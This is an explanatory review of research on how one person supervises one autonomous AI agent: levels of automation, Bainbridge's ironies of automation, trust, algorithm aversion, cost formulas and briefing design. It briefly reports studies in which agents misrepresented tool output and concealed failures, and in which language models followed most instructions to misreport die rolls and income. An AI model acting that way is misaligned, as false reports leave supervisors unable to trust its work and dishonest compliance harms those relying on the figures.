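# Supervising one autonomous agent: what research on delegation and oversight has established

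## One supervisor and one agent: the arrangement and its terms

Supervisory control is the human work of starting, watching and adjusting a system that otherwise runs by itself. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1960s in spacecraft, undersea vehicles, aircraft, power stations and factory robots. In 2025 and 2026 it spread through ordinary office work as people began giving tasks to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that act through tools such as a command line, a browser or email.

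The supervisor is the one person who assigns the work, may intervene in it and answers for the result. The agent is the one subordinate system that carries out the assignment and chooses at least some of its own steps. Delegation means giving the agent a task and limited authority to decide how to do it. Most of the research concerns older systems described as automation (autopilots, plant controllers, driving systems), and much of the difficulty is in knowing which findings apply to AI agents.

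### The supervisor's five roles

The standard account of supervisory control comes from Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at MIT. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) explain the term by analogy with a human staff in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. A manager gives general directives, and staff members turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries. The more capable the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also senses the results of its own actions and responds to them. The person gives it only a blanket authorization and cannot be aware of everything that happens.

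The supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps. The supervisor first plans what the automation should do and when it should stop, then teaches the system by putting the plan into a form it can carry out, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing. While the system works, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments, or intervenes to stop the task, start another or take over by hand. The last step is learning from the experience to plan better next time. Adjustments during monitoring follow one another quickly, but the lessons of a job may take a long time to reach the next plan.

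Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, add that the need to monitor and intervene depends on the quality of the planning and instruction, so a careless briefing leads to more supervision later. Another list, from the professional society HFES, includes a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. This addition is sensible because a person can see that something has gone wrong without yet knowing what.

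### How much to automate

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed a scale of automation while studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Sheridan's later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, explains why: the popular view at the time was that a system was either automated or it was not. Critics objected that the scale did not help designers choose a level. Sheridan's reply is that the original report never had that aim. Chen and colleagues give the ten levels in roughly this form:

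| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | The computer narrows the choice to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one alternative |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
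| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer makes all decisions and ignores the person |

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It has four functions, and an agent that cleans up a company's customer list performs all of them. Fetching the records from the database is information acquisition. Comparing names and addresses to estimate which records match is information analysis. Choosing whether to merge a record, delete it or leave it alone is decision and action selection. Writing the change to the database is action implementation.

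A cautious supervisor might leave the fetching and comparing entirely to the agent but keep the writing at level 5. At that level, the software shows the supervisor a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse one action before it happens.

### How an AI agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop, which Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes in its documentation. The software gives the model the supervisor's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the conversation so far. The model responds with text, a request for one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or editing a file. The software runs the tools and returns the results to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer.

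In an example from the software developer Simon Willison, the prompt contains a description of a weather tool and a question about San Francisco. The model writes a request for the tool that includes the city's name. The surrounding program extracts the request, runs the look-up and puts the result, 61 degrees and partly cloudy, into a new prompt so that the model can answer the question. Most coding agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these execute code. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to the company's coding agent, calls the surrounding program a "harness" and notes that the user can interrupt at any point to redirect the work or add information.

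This design can give the supervisor two records of the same job. The harness runs the tool calls, so it can record the agent's actions in an execution log that the agent does not write. The model writes the closing message, which is the agent's self-report, and nothing in the loop ensures that it matches the log.

An autopilot holds the course and altitude the pilot has set, and its makers can test it against the conditions they expect, whereas an AI agent takes on tasks that nobody specified when it was built. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these systems work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions, or every failure, in advance. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which often leaves gaps. For example, "remove the duplicates" doesn't specify whether a father and son with the same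 name at the same address are one customer or two.

AI agents also differ from earlier automation in that they report on their own work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented the output of tools, gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or produced reports that concealed failures. Instruments could mislead too, and Sheridan and Hennessy already described operators wondering whether to trust the warning indicators. But an agent can also write a fluent explanation of why all went well, which a faulty gauge cannot do. The AI agent is closer than any autopilot to the staff member in the 1984 analogy, and it has the same drawback, which is that the manager learns about the work mostly from whoever did it.

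### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers who regard the operator as unreliable try to remove the operator from the system, but leave the operator the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator's job shrinks to monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails, and the automation takes away the practice that both tasks require.

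Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has been monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the process fades as well, because people retrieve most easily what they use often. Operators also need time to build awareness of the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, they would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over at once doesn't have that time, and tends to be needed when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

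Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge, citing vigilance studies from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making the operator keep a written log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The operator is also expected to check that the computer is working properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. When the computer decides faster and weighs more factors, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Bainbridge also suggested that the automated plants of the day may have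 been relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand.

The paper argues from industrial practice and other people's studies and contains no new experiment; later researchers measured the loss of skill and the difficulty of taking over. Mitchell and colleagues, also in a position paper, hold that the argument applies to AI agents. Some of their evidence concerns agents directly. Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code which passed its tests was correct. This confirms that supervisors take shortcuts in checking, but not that they have lost the ability to check. Other evidence in their paper comes from chatbots and essay writing. The half-hour limit comes from 1950 studies of people watching for rare signals, which cannot establish whether it holds for someone reading an AI agent's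 output.

Part of the argument probably applies less strictly to AI agents. Bainbridge's operator had to judge a process as it ran, while someone who delegates a report or a database clean-up can often inspect the finished result before anyone relies on it. That is not possible when the agent sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file.

### What each kind of study can show

In a laboratory experiment, the researcher controls the conditions and can therefore say what caused a difference between groups, but the setting is less realistic. Sheridan and Hennessy thought it very difficult to justify using college students to study decision making in supervisory control, because the behavior being studied depends on long practice. One member of their workshop estimated that a typical case requires at least 100 to 400 hours of practice. Sheridan and Hennessy also warned against basing design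 recommendations strictly on laboratory results.

Simulators let researchers stage an emergency and repeat it with experienced operators. However, participants who expect trouble may behave differently from operators on a dull shift, where emergencies are rare. Each run also differs somewhat because the operator's actions change the scenario.

Usage logs record what people did with a real product, such as how often they approved an action or interrupted the agent. They can cover a large number of users doing their own work, but they do not show why people acted, for example whether an approval was a careful judgment or a reflex. Interviews supply the reasons and habits, but operators often cannot describe what they know and sometimes act differently from how they say they do.

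Incident reports describe real failures with real stakes. They establish that a failure can happen and may show how, but they don't give a failure rate because uneventful runs go unreported. They also take a lot of time to use well. In a study of nuclear plant failures that Sheridan and Hennessy discuss, the investigators needed nearly 120 hours to reconstruct the decisions in each event, and they had access to only four major events. They advised combining methods, so a finding that appears in both a controlled experiment and real use deserves more confidence than a finding from only one of them.

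### Why study a single pair

Much of the research on supervising machines is about how many one person can handle. Chen and colleagues report an experiment in which performance began to fall beyond 16 missiles, close to the limit of 17 aircraft found in studies of air traffic control. Other researchers found lower limits, and in many cases people could effectively supervise fewer vehicles when the vehicles needed more manual work. When someone supervising twenty vehicles misses a fault, the obvious explanation is that they had too many to watch.

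When supervision of a single agent fails, the cause cannot be that the supervisor had too many agents to watch. It must lie in the briefing, the agent's reports, the supervisor's attention or knowledge, or the means of stepping in. The supervisor can still be overloaded, because one AI agent can generate steps and text faster than anyone can review them. In that case, the remedy is to change what the agent shows or how fast it works.

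Many AI products now run several agents at once, which limits how far research on one supervisor and one agent applies to them. A University of Virginia course on Claude Code describes one main loop that can start sub-agents in parallel. Mitchell and colleagues note that when one component, an orchestrator, manages several agents, failures can arise between the agents, as when one does not pass on information that another needs. Research on pairs is still relevant to how the supervisor works with a lead agent, but it does not cover errors among the agents below it.

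### A worked example: 1,000 customer records

The customer list can serve as a running example, with invented figures. An agent must merge or delete 1,000 records that may be duplicates. By hand the job takes ten hours at $50 an hour, and the person gets 1% of the records wrong. The agent needs a 30-minute briefing and gets 2% wrong. A full review takes 12 seconds a record and catches 70% of the errors. If the supervisor's time also costs $50 an hour, the choices compare as follows:

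| Way of doing the job | Human time | Cost of that time | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 10 hours | $500 | 10 |
| Agent, no review | 30 minutes | $25 | 20 |
| Agent, full review | 3 hours 50 minutes | about $192 | 6 |

The table leaves out the fee for running the agent and the time needed to repair the errors the review finds. The 70% detection rate is an assumption, and the number of errors left after the review depends on it. The review takes three hours and twenty minutes, and the supervisor comes to an error once every ten minutes on average. If tiredness or trust in the agent reduced detection to 50%, ten errors would remain, as many as when the work is done by hand, but the cost would still be well under half. Whether the review is worth its $167 depends on how much a wrongly merged customer costs the company.

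## Choosing which tasks to hand over

Delegating a task makes sense when the time it saves, after briefing and checking, outweighs the harm from errors that the check misses. The customer-list example gave the hours and the number of errors for three ways of doing the job. To choose between them, the supervisor also needs to know how much harm an error does.

### The comparison of costs

Let w be the hourly cost of the supervisor's time, n the number of items and L the cost of one uncaught error. Doing the job by hand takes T hours and leaves a share q of the items wrong. Delegating it takes B hours of briefing and C hours of checking. The agent gets a share p of the items wrong, and the check catches a share d of those errors. The costs are then:

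- By hand: wT + nqL
- Delegated: w(B + C) + np(1 − d)L

If nobody reviews the work, C and d are both zero. For the customer list, the formulas give these totals:

| Way of doing the job | Cost of time | Errors left | Total at $20 an error | Total at $100 an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $500 | 10 | $700 | $1,500 |
| Agent, full review | $192 | 6 | $312 | $792 |
| Agent, no review | $25 | 20 | $425 | $2,025 |

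Delegation with a full review is cheapest whether an error costs $20 or $100. Delegation without review is second best at $20 but worst at $100, because almost all of its cost comes from errors. It is cheaper than working by hand only when an error costs less than $47.50. The review costs $167 and catches 14 errors, so it saves money when an error costs more than about $12.

If each error costs $100, a review that caught only a third of the agent's errors would make delegation slightly more expensive than doing the work by hand.

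The size of the job matters too, because the briefing takes half an hour however long the list is. If each error costs $20, a list of fewer than about 60 records is cheaper to clean by hand. In *Trust in automation*, a research review, Lee and See note that operators may not use automation they trust when the effort of engaging it outweighs the benefit. So a supervisor who has full confidence in the agent may still be sensible not to delegate a small job.

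An average cost per error can obscure a rare but very large loss. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the only copy of the list, which would cost $500,000, and that a person working by hand would never do this. This risk adds $500 to the expected cost of delegating. At $20 an error, delegation with review now costs $812, more than working by hand. Reviewing the finished work would not reduce this risk, but keeping a backup copy would remove most of it.

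A supervisor can hand over only part of a job, for example by letting the agent compare records but requiring approval before it changes them. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Barnes, Chen and Hill consider filtering information a good candidate for automation but say that choosing an action with important consequences usually requires human oversight.

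### What principal-agent theory adds

The cost formula assumes that the agent's error rate is known, but economists who study delegation between people assume that the person who does the work knows more about it than the person who ordered it. In principal-agent theory, a principal engages an agent whose interests differ from the principal's. Hidden information is anything relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as how difficult a case is or how skilled the agent is. Hidden action means that the principal sees the result but not the effort behind it, and so cannot tell laziness from bad luck. The usual remedy is to tie pay to results, which motivates the agent but also lowers the agent's pay when bad luck spoils the result.

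*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a principal and an agent both investigate a set of possible projects, some of which would be disastrous. A principal who learns which project is best picks it. A principal who learns nothing accepts the agent's proposal if their interests overlap enough, and if neither learns anything, they do nothing. Suppose the principal finds the answer 30% of the time and the agent 80%, independently of each other. The principal then decides from their own knowledge in 30% of cases and accepts the agent's proposal in 56%, despite having formal authority over all of them.

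In the model, close supervision also reduces the agent's initiative, because a principal who investigates more overrules the agent more often, which gives the agent less reason to investigate. Handing over formal authority encourages initiative, but the principal loses some control.

An AI agent earns no wage, so the part of the theory about pay does not apply. The nearest thing to an incentive is the training the model received from its developer, which the supervisor cannot change. There is also no obvious reason why rejecting an AI agent's proposals would make it investigate less later.

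Hidden information remains a problem, because the agent may have read all 1,000 records when the supervisor has read none. Hidden action takes a different form, because the execution log can show every tool call. The supervisor would still need time to read the log, and that should count as time spent checking.

The distinction between formal and real authority probably carries over best to AI agents. If a supervisor approves every merge of duplicate customer records without reading it, the supervisor has formal authority over the customer list, but the agent has real authority. This matters even if the agent has no selfish interests, because it may understand "duplicate" differently from the supervisor. The argument is by analogy, since Aghion and Tirole modeled people in organizations, and their account appears to be untested with AI agents.

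### Trust compared with self-confidence

Supervisors rarely know either error rate in the cost formula, the agent's or their own. Instead, they have a sense of how good the agent is and how good they are themselves, which psychologists have measured as trust and self-confidence.

Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments in a simulated pasteurization plant. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an early experiment of this kind. Participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each to automatic or manual. They completed ten training trials and fifty experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40.

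Operators in Lee's experiments rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. They tended to use the automation when their trust exceeded their self-confidence. In the second experiment, a statistical model combining the two ratings with each person's standing bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in use of the automatic controllers. The same pattern appeared in a third experiment with different faults. Models of this type also use earlier values in the series, so some of the fit may reflect habit.

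People can act on the comparison and still choose badly. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when disturbances affected their manual control of the plant, very few switched to automatic. They kept manual control even when it led to a catastrophic failure.

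In the cost formula, trust is a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, and self-confidence is an estimate of one's own. The difference between them leaves out briefing, checking and the cost of an error. A supervisor who relied only on this difference would make the same choice about the customer list whether an error cost $20 or $100, although delegating without review costs less than doing the work by hand in one case and more in the other. Whether supervisors of AI agents decide this way appears to be untested.

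### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

Trust can also fall too far after a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five studies in which a total of 2,367 participants chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's. In the first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done. Some first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves and learned the results, some did both, and a control group did neither. All then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

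The model was the better choice in every condition of every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasts about the business students, and 90–97% larger when ranking US states by number of departing airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better, and even they chose it less often than people who had not seen it perform. This last difference was statistically significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

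The participants' ratings suggest that this happened because seeing the model's forecasts lowered their confidence in it. In the first study, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing a person's mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in that person, although those mistakes were larger than the model's. People were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves.

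These participants faced an all-or-nothing choice and could not correct the model. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A supervisor can usually correct an AI agent's work or give it new instructions, so the aversion may be weaker with agents, but neither paper tested that.

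### Misjudging one's own ability

In the forecasting studies, people chose once for a whole batch. Delegation often involves choosing item by item, and people can do this badly even when they are happy to use the machine. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which each participant classified 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, with ten possible answers for each. Some participants could pass any image to an image-recognition program whose overall accuracy they knew. They earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it was their own or the program's.

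The program alone classified 77.0% of the images correctly and people alone 71.7%. People who could delegate images to the program reached 74.0%, which was not significantly better than people alone and was worse than the program. The researchers then reversed the arrangement by pairing the program's answers with those of another group of participants. The program's answer counted if its confidence score was at least as high as average human accuracy, and otherwise the person's answer counted. Accuracy rose to 87.0%, close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the images would have achieved.

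A second experiment, with 453 people, tested why. One group could delegate freely, a second was advised to delegate whenever they were less than fully certain, and for a third the software delegated automatically in those cases. People delegated 13% of images in the first group, compared with about 34% in each of the other two, so those given the advice were willing to follow it. But accuracy was only slightly higher, at 76.7% with the advice and 77.5% with automatic delegation, compared with 74.8% in the first group. Even with automatic delegation, accuracy was not significantly different from that of the program working alone.

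Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lacked "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they know. Participants recognized which of the easier images were easy, but among images that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, their certainty was unrelated to actual difficulty. Their self-assessments were still somewhat informative. In the group that delegated freely, people were right on 87% of the images they kept and felt sure of, but on only 43% of those they kept but felt least sure of. In a further experiment, people saw the correct answer and the program's answer after every image, but this changed neither their accuracy nor how often they delegated.

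This seems to conflict with the forecasting studies, since people here saw the program err and used it as much as before. But the tasks differ, and participants in this last experiment delegated only about 12% of the images in either case, so delegation had little room to fall.

A fourth way to clean the customer list, based on the reversed arrangement, is for the agent to merge the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to the supervisor. Suppose it sends 100 records that contain 14 of its 20 errors. The supervisor settles them by hand in an hour and gets two wrong, which leaves eight errors in the list. Including the briefing, this costs $235 if each remaining error costs $20, less than the $312 for a full review. If each error costs $100, the total is $875, somewhat more than the $792 for a full review.

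This depends on the agent's ability to predict its own errors. The image program's confidence scores were accurate enough for this, and the method still helped when the researchers blurred the images and the program's accuracy fell to 54%. But the result may not hold for an AI agent, which has to detect its own uncertainty in the middle of a long task rather than score one photograph. Researchers also appear not to have tested whether people delegate to AI agents as badly as they delegated images.

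### When a person and an AI system share a decision

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but better than people alone, by 0.64.

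Who was better to begin with made the largest difference. When people outperformed the AI system, adding the system improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI system was better, adding a person made the result worse than leaving the system alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the review shows both effects with the same design and an equally accurate AI system:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
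|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. This fits the photograph experiments, in which people were less accurate than the program and were poor judges of their own answers. If so, a supervisor's corrections are least reliable on tasks where the agent is stronger, which are also the most attractive tasks to delegate.

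The average comes mostly from decision aids, since in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after receiving the machine's input. About 85% of the results concerned choices among fixed options, for which the average effect was −0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, it was +0.19. This gain was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the two kinds of task was. Work given to AI agents is often more like creating something, and the supervisor checks it afterwards instead of receiving advice before a choice. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence against reviewing an AI agent's work.

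*Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a summary from the Max Planck Society, describes a later study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people with AI models were more accurate than either kind alone, because the two made different errors, which canceled out. But the study pooled their diagnoses, whereas a supervisor who reads the agent's answer first may be drawn toward it. To get the same benefit, the supervisor would have to judge at least a sample of the customer records before seeing the agent's decisions, which would mean doing that part of the job twice.

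### Delegation and dishonesty

The cost formula also assumes that the supervisor would ask for the same thing whoever did the work. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which people reported the results of ten die rolls that only they had seen. A reported one paid one cent and a reported six paid six cents, so lying was profitable. In the first study, 597 people either made the reports themselves or delegated them to a machine in one of three ways:

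| Who reported, and how people gave instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Self-report | 95% |
| Machine, with a rule for each result of the die | about 75% |
| Machine, with a choice of example data to train it | about 50% |
| Machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave much the same results, although these participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as liars. People who turn a dial toward profit can leave the method to the machine, so they don't have to spell out the lie as they would in a rule that reports every one as a six.

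People usually brief AI agents in ordinary language, which tempted them to cheat less than the dial did. In one study, 390 people wrote their own instructions and classified about a quarter of those instructions as asking for some cheating. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked people to. But in a similar game about declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of the income on average and people to declare slightly more, 85.0%.

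The larger difference was in how often the agents obeyed. Human agents followed roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models followed about 95% of them in the die game and 60% in the tax game. The most effective countermeasure was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of each person's instructions. General reminders about honesty were less effective.

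The stakes in the study were a few cents, and newer models have since replaced the four it tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the exact rates of obedience probably no longer hold. The models also only had to report numbers, without making a long series of tool calls. Still, a human assistant may refuse an improper request, and a supervisor who delegates to an AI agent may lose that safeguard. This matters most for work in which someone gains from a false figure, such as expense claims, sales reports and tax forms. Cleaning a customer list also belongs in this group if the supervisor's bonus depends on the number of active customers. In that case, "Keep the count as high as you reasonably can" is a riskier instruction than a written rule for what counts as a duplicate.

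### Tasks that depend on one another

A more basic objection is that one cannot evaluate tasks separately and then assign each to whoever does it more efficiently. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues make this argument about robots and software agents in *Coactive Design*. They criticize earlier approaches, including Sheridan's supervisory control, for concentrating on who does what and how independently. They argue that design should start from interdependence, the ways one party's work relies on the other's.

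Some of these links are strict, as when one step needs the output of another. Others are "soft", meaning the work can go on without them, but a warning or a progress report would change how someone does it. For example, the customer-list agent could finish without mentioning that a whole region uses a shared billing address, but the supervisor would want to know this before judging the merges. Johnson and colleagues add that whoever relies on another's work must monitor it, and that the other party may need to make its progress visible. Handing over a task therefore creates new coordination work. They also cite the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a human activity without otherwise changing how the system operates.

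Johnson and colleagues offer only slight evidence of their own, from a pilot in which twelve people, in teams of two to eight, searched nine rooms for colored blocks and delivered them in a set order. About 60% of their communication was progress updates and reports of where the blocks were, although they could have finished the task without much of it. As the required order became more complex, they tried to coordinate more often. No machine took part, and the researchers draw no firm conclusions from the pilot.

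Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the decision tasks in their review might have gone better if the AI systems had done only the parts at which they were clearly superior. Only three of their experiments had divided the work in advance, and the average effect in those was +0.22, with a confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is compatible with a sizable loss as well as a large gain. The evidence doesn't settle whether a fixed division of labor helps, and neither source tested AI agents.

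The objection adds a term to the cost formula for coordination, which includes answering the agent's questions, reading its updates and passing on what the supervisor has learned. If each error in the customer list costs $20, delegation with review would still cost less than working by hand even if coordination took seven and a half hours.

The objection also means that the agent's and the supervisor's error rates are not fixed, since each one's rate depends on what the other passes on. Suppose the supervisor spends an hour, at $50, explaining which families and companies share an address, and this halves the agent's error rate. If the review still catches 70% of the errors, three remain instead of six. If each error costs $20, the hour saves $60 and is barely worth spending. If each costs $100, it saves $300 and is clearly worth it.

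## Giving the assignment and setting its limits

The hour spent explaining shared addresses is part of the briefing, where the supervisor can prevent errors instead of looking for them afterwards. A complete assignment has five parts. The goal is the result the supervisor wants, and the constraints are outcomes or methods the agent must avoid. The permitted actions are those it may take without asking. The stopping conditions are signs that it should halt even if the work is unfinished. The test of success is a check that someone can run on the result. The test has to be separate from the goal because a goal can be hard to observe. For example, nobody can tell by looking at a customer list whether it has exactly one record for each customer.

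### A weak and a strong briefing

A weak briefing for the customer list would be "Remove the duplicates." It leaves the agent to decide what a duplicate is, which address to keep when two records disagree, and whether it may delete anything. A strong briefing settles these questions in advance:

| Part | What the supervisor writes | Errors it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One record for each customer. A customer is one person or one branch of a company. | Merging two branches of the same company |
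| Constraints | Never merge two people unless their dates of birth match. If addresses differ, keep the newer one. | Merging a father and son; losing a current address |
| Permitted actions | Read the original list. Merge records, or mark them for deletion, only in a copy. Do not contact customers. | Destroying the only copy; emailing customers to ask where they live |
| Conditions for stopping | Stop after the first 50 records and wait for a reply. Stop if more than one record in ten has no date of birth. | Repeating a misunderstanding 1,000 times |
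| Test of success | Every original record number appears once in a list of changes, with a reason. Thirty merges picked at random follow the rules. | Records that disappear without anyone noticing |

Writing this takes the half hour already counted in the cost of delegating. Suppose the agent gets 60 records wrong with the weak briefing and 20 with the strong one. A full review that catches 70% of the errors leaves 18 in the first case and six in the second. At $20 per remaining error, the whole job costs about $530 with the weak briefing and $312 with the strong one.

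The strong briefing still has gaps. For example, it gives no guidance on a woman who appears under two surnames because she married.

### Delegation interfaces

Researchers who design controls for unmanned vehicles have worked on how to give instructions at different levels of detail. Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, distinguishes five methods, each with a matching duty for the subordinate. The examples here come from the customer list:

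| Method | The subordinate's duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that this is impossible | One record for each customer |
| Plan | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that this is impossible | Sort by postcode, compare names, then merge |
| Constraint | Avoid the action or state, or report that this is impossible | Never merge people with different dates of birth |
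| Stipulation | Perform the action or reach the state, or report that this is impossible | Give a reason for every merge |
| Policy | Choose whatever scores best under the supervisor's priorities | A wrong merge is five times as bad as a missed duplicate |

A supervisor who dictates a plan takes on the risk that the plan is wrong, since the subordinate's only duty is to follow it. A policy is useful for cases that nobody foresaw. Under the policy in the table, the agent should merge the two surnames only if it is more than five-sixths sure they belong to the same woman.

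All five methods depend on the supervisor and the machine using words in the same way. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, therefore argue that delegation requires a shared task hierarchy. Each task divides into subtasks, down to actions the machine can carry out. The supervisor can assign a whole task or specify some of its parts in detail. Miller and Parasuraman call their design a "playbook", after the set of plays that a sports team learns.

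Miller describes a prototype for planning missions with unmanned combat aircraft. When an operator selects "Airfield Denial", the software already includes an approach, an attack and a return in the mission. The operator must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then leave the rest to the planning software or specify more, such as whether the aircraft approach in formation. A plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections. If the targets are beyond the aircraft's fuel range, the software reports that it cannot produce a workable plan. The prototype handled plans and stipulations, but it would have needed changes to accept a bare goal or a prohibition.

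In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple playbook in three experiments. Participants supervised up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag against an equally large team. They could assign plays, steer the robots by hand or do both. The playbook raised the success rate and shortened missions when the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defense. Participants also did better when they could combine plays with manual control, though this took slightly more work. In the third experiment, flexible interfaces worked better than restricted ones with four robots but not with eight.

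These experiments used several robots, so they are indirect evidence about supervising one agent. Flexible control takes attention, and someone with a single agent has more attention to spare. But playbooks are useful partly because one command can direct a whole team, which doesn't help with one agent.

An AI agent accepts all five kinds of instruction in ordinary language, but it lacks the shared hierarchy. Engineers had built the meaning of "Airfield Denial" into the planning software. Nobody has done the same for "clean up the customer list", so the supervisor cannot look up what the agent takes it to mean. Asking the agent for a written plan partly makes up for this. No one appears to have tested whether a playbook would improve the supervision of a single AI agent.

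### Who adjusts the automation

The right amount of freedom can change during a job. In adaptable automation the person changes it, while in adaptive automation the system does, for example when the person's performance falls. Freedy, Weltman and colleagues (2007) argue in *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness and Reduction of Workload* that the user should be in charge, because a system that changes without the user's approval or knowledge becomes unpredictable, which may outweigh the benefits of automation. They proposed a design for controlling several vehicles but reported no results.

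*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarizes a series of US Air Force experiments with simulated drones. In one, the software took over more of an image-analysis task when the participant's performance fell. Participants did better with this than with a fixed level of automation, and they preferred it. But a later experiment with 24 participants compared it with automation that changed at set times, regardless of performance, and found no significant difference. The earlier benefit may therefore have come simply from changing the level of automation, perhaps because the changes held people's attention.

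Another of these experiments compared the two approaches directly. Participants were slightly better at a separate task of detecting changes when they set the level themselves, but they took slightly longer over the images. Choosing a level seems to keep people alert, but it is extra work. Highly extraverted participants tended to pick the level at which the software acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred the level at which it needed their consent first.

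In the same program of research, people performed better when two linked tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was high and the other low. Ruff and Calhoun attribute the difference to people losing track of which setting was in effect. This supports using a few simple approval rules for the customer list instead of a different rule for each kind of record.

*Teaming with Technology*, a review of research on adaptive automation, is more favorable to systems that adjust themselves. It reports lower workload and moderate gains in performance across studies, but also risks when the switching is opaque or badly timed. It favors changes that users can see and quickly override. Giving users a choice does not always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much information a system showed them used it no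 more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

The evidence only slightly favors having the person make the adjustments. The Air Force experiments that compared the approaches involved several vehicles, and the comparison appears to be untested with AI agents. A supervisor can still use the adaptable approach with the customer list by approving each of the first 50 merges and, if they are correct, letting the agent continue alone.

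### Editing the plan before the agent starts

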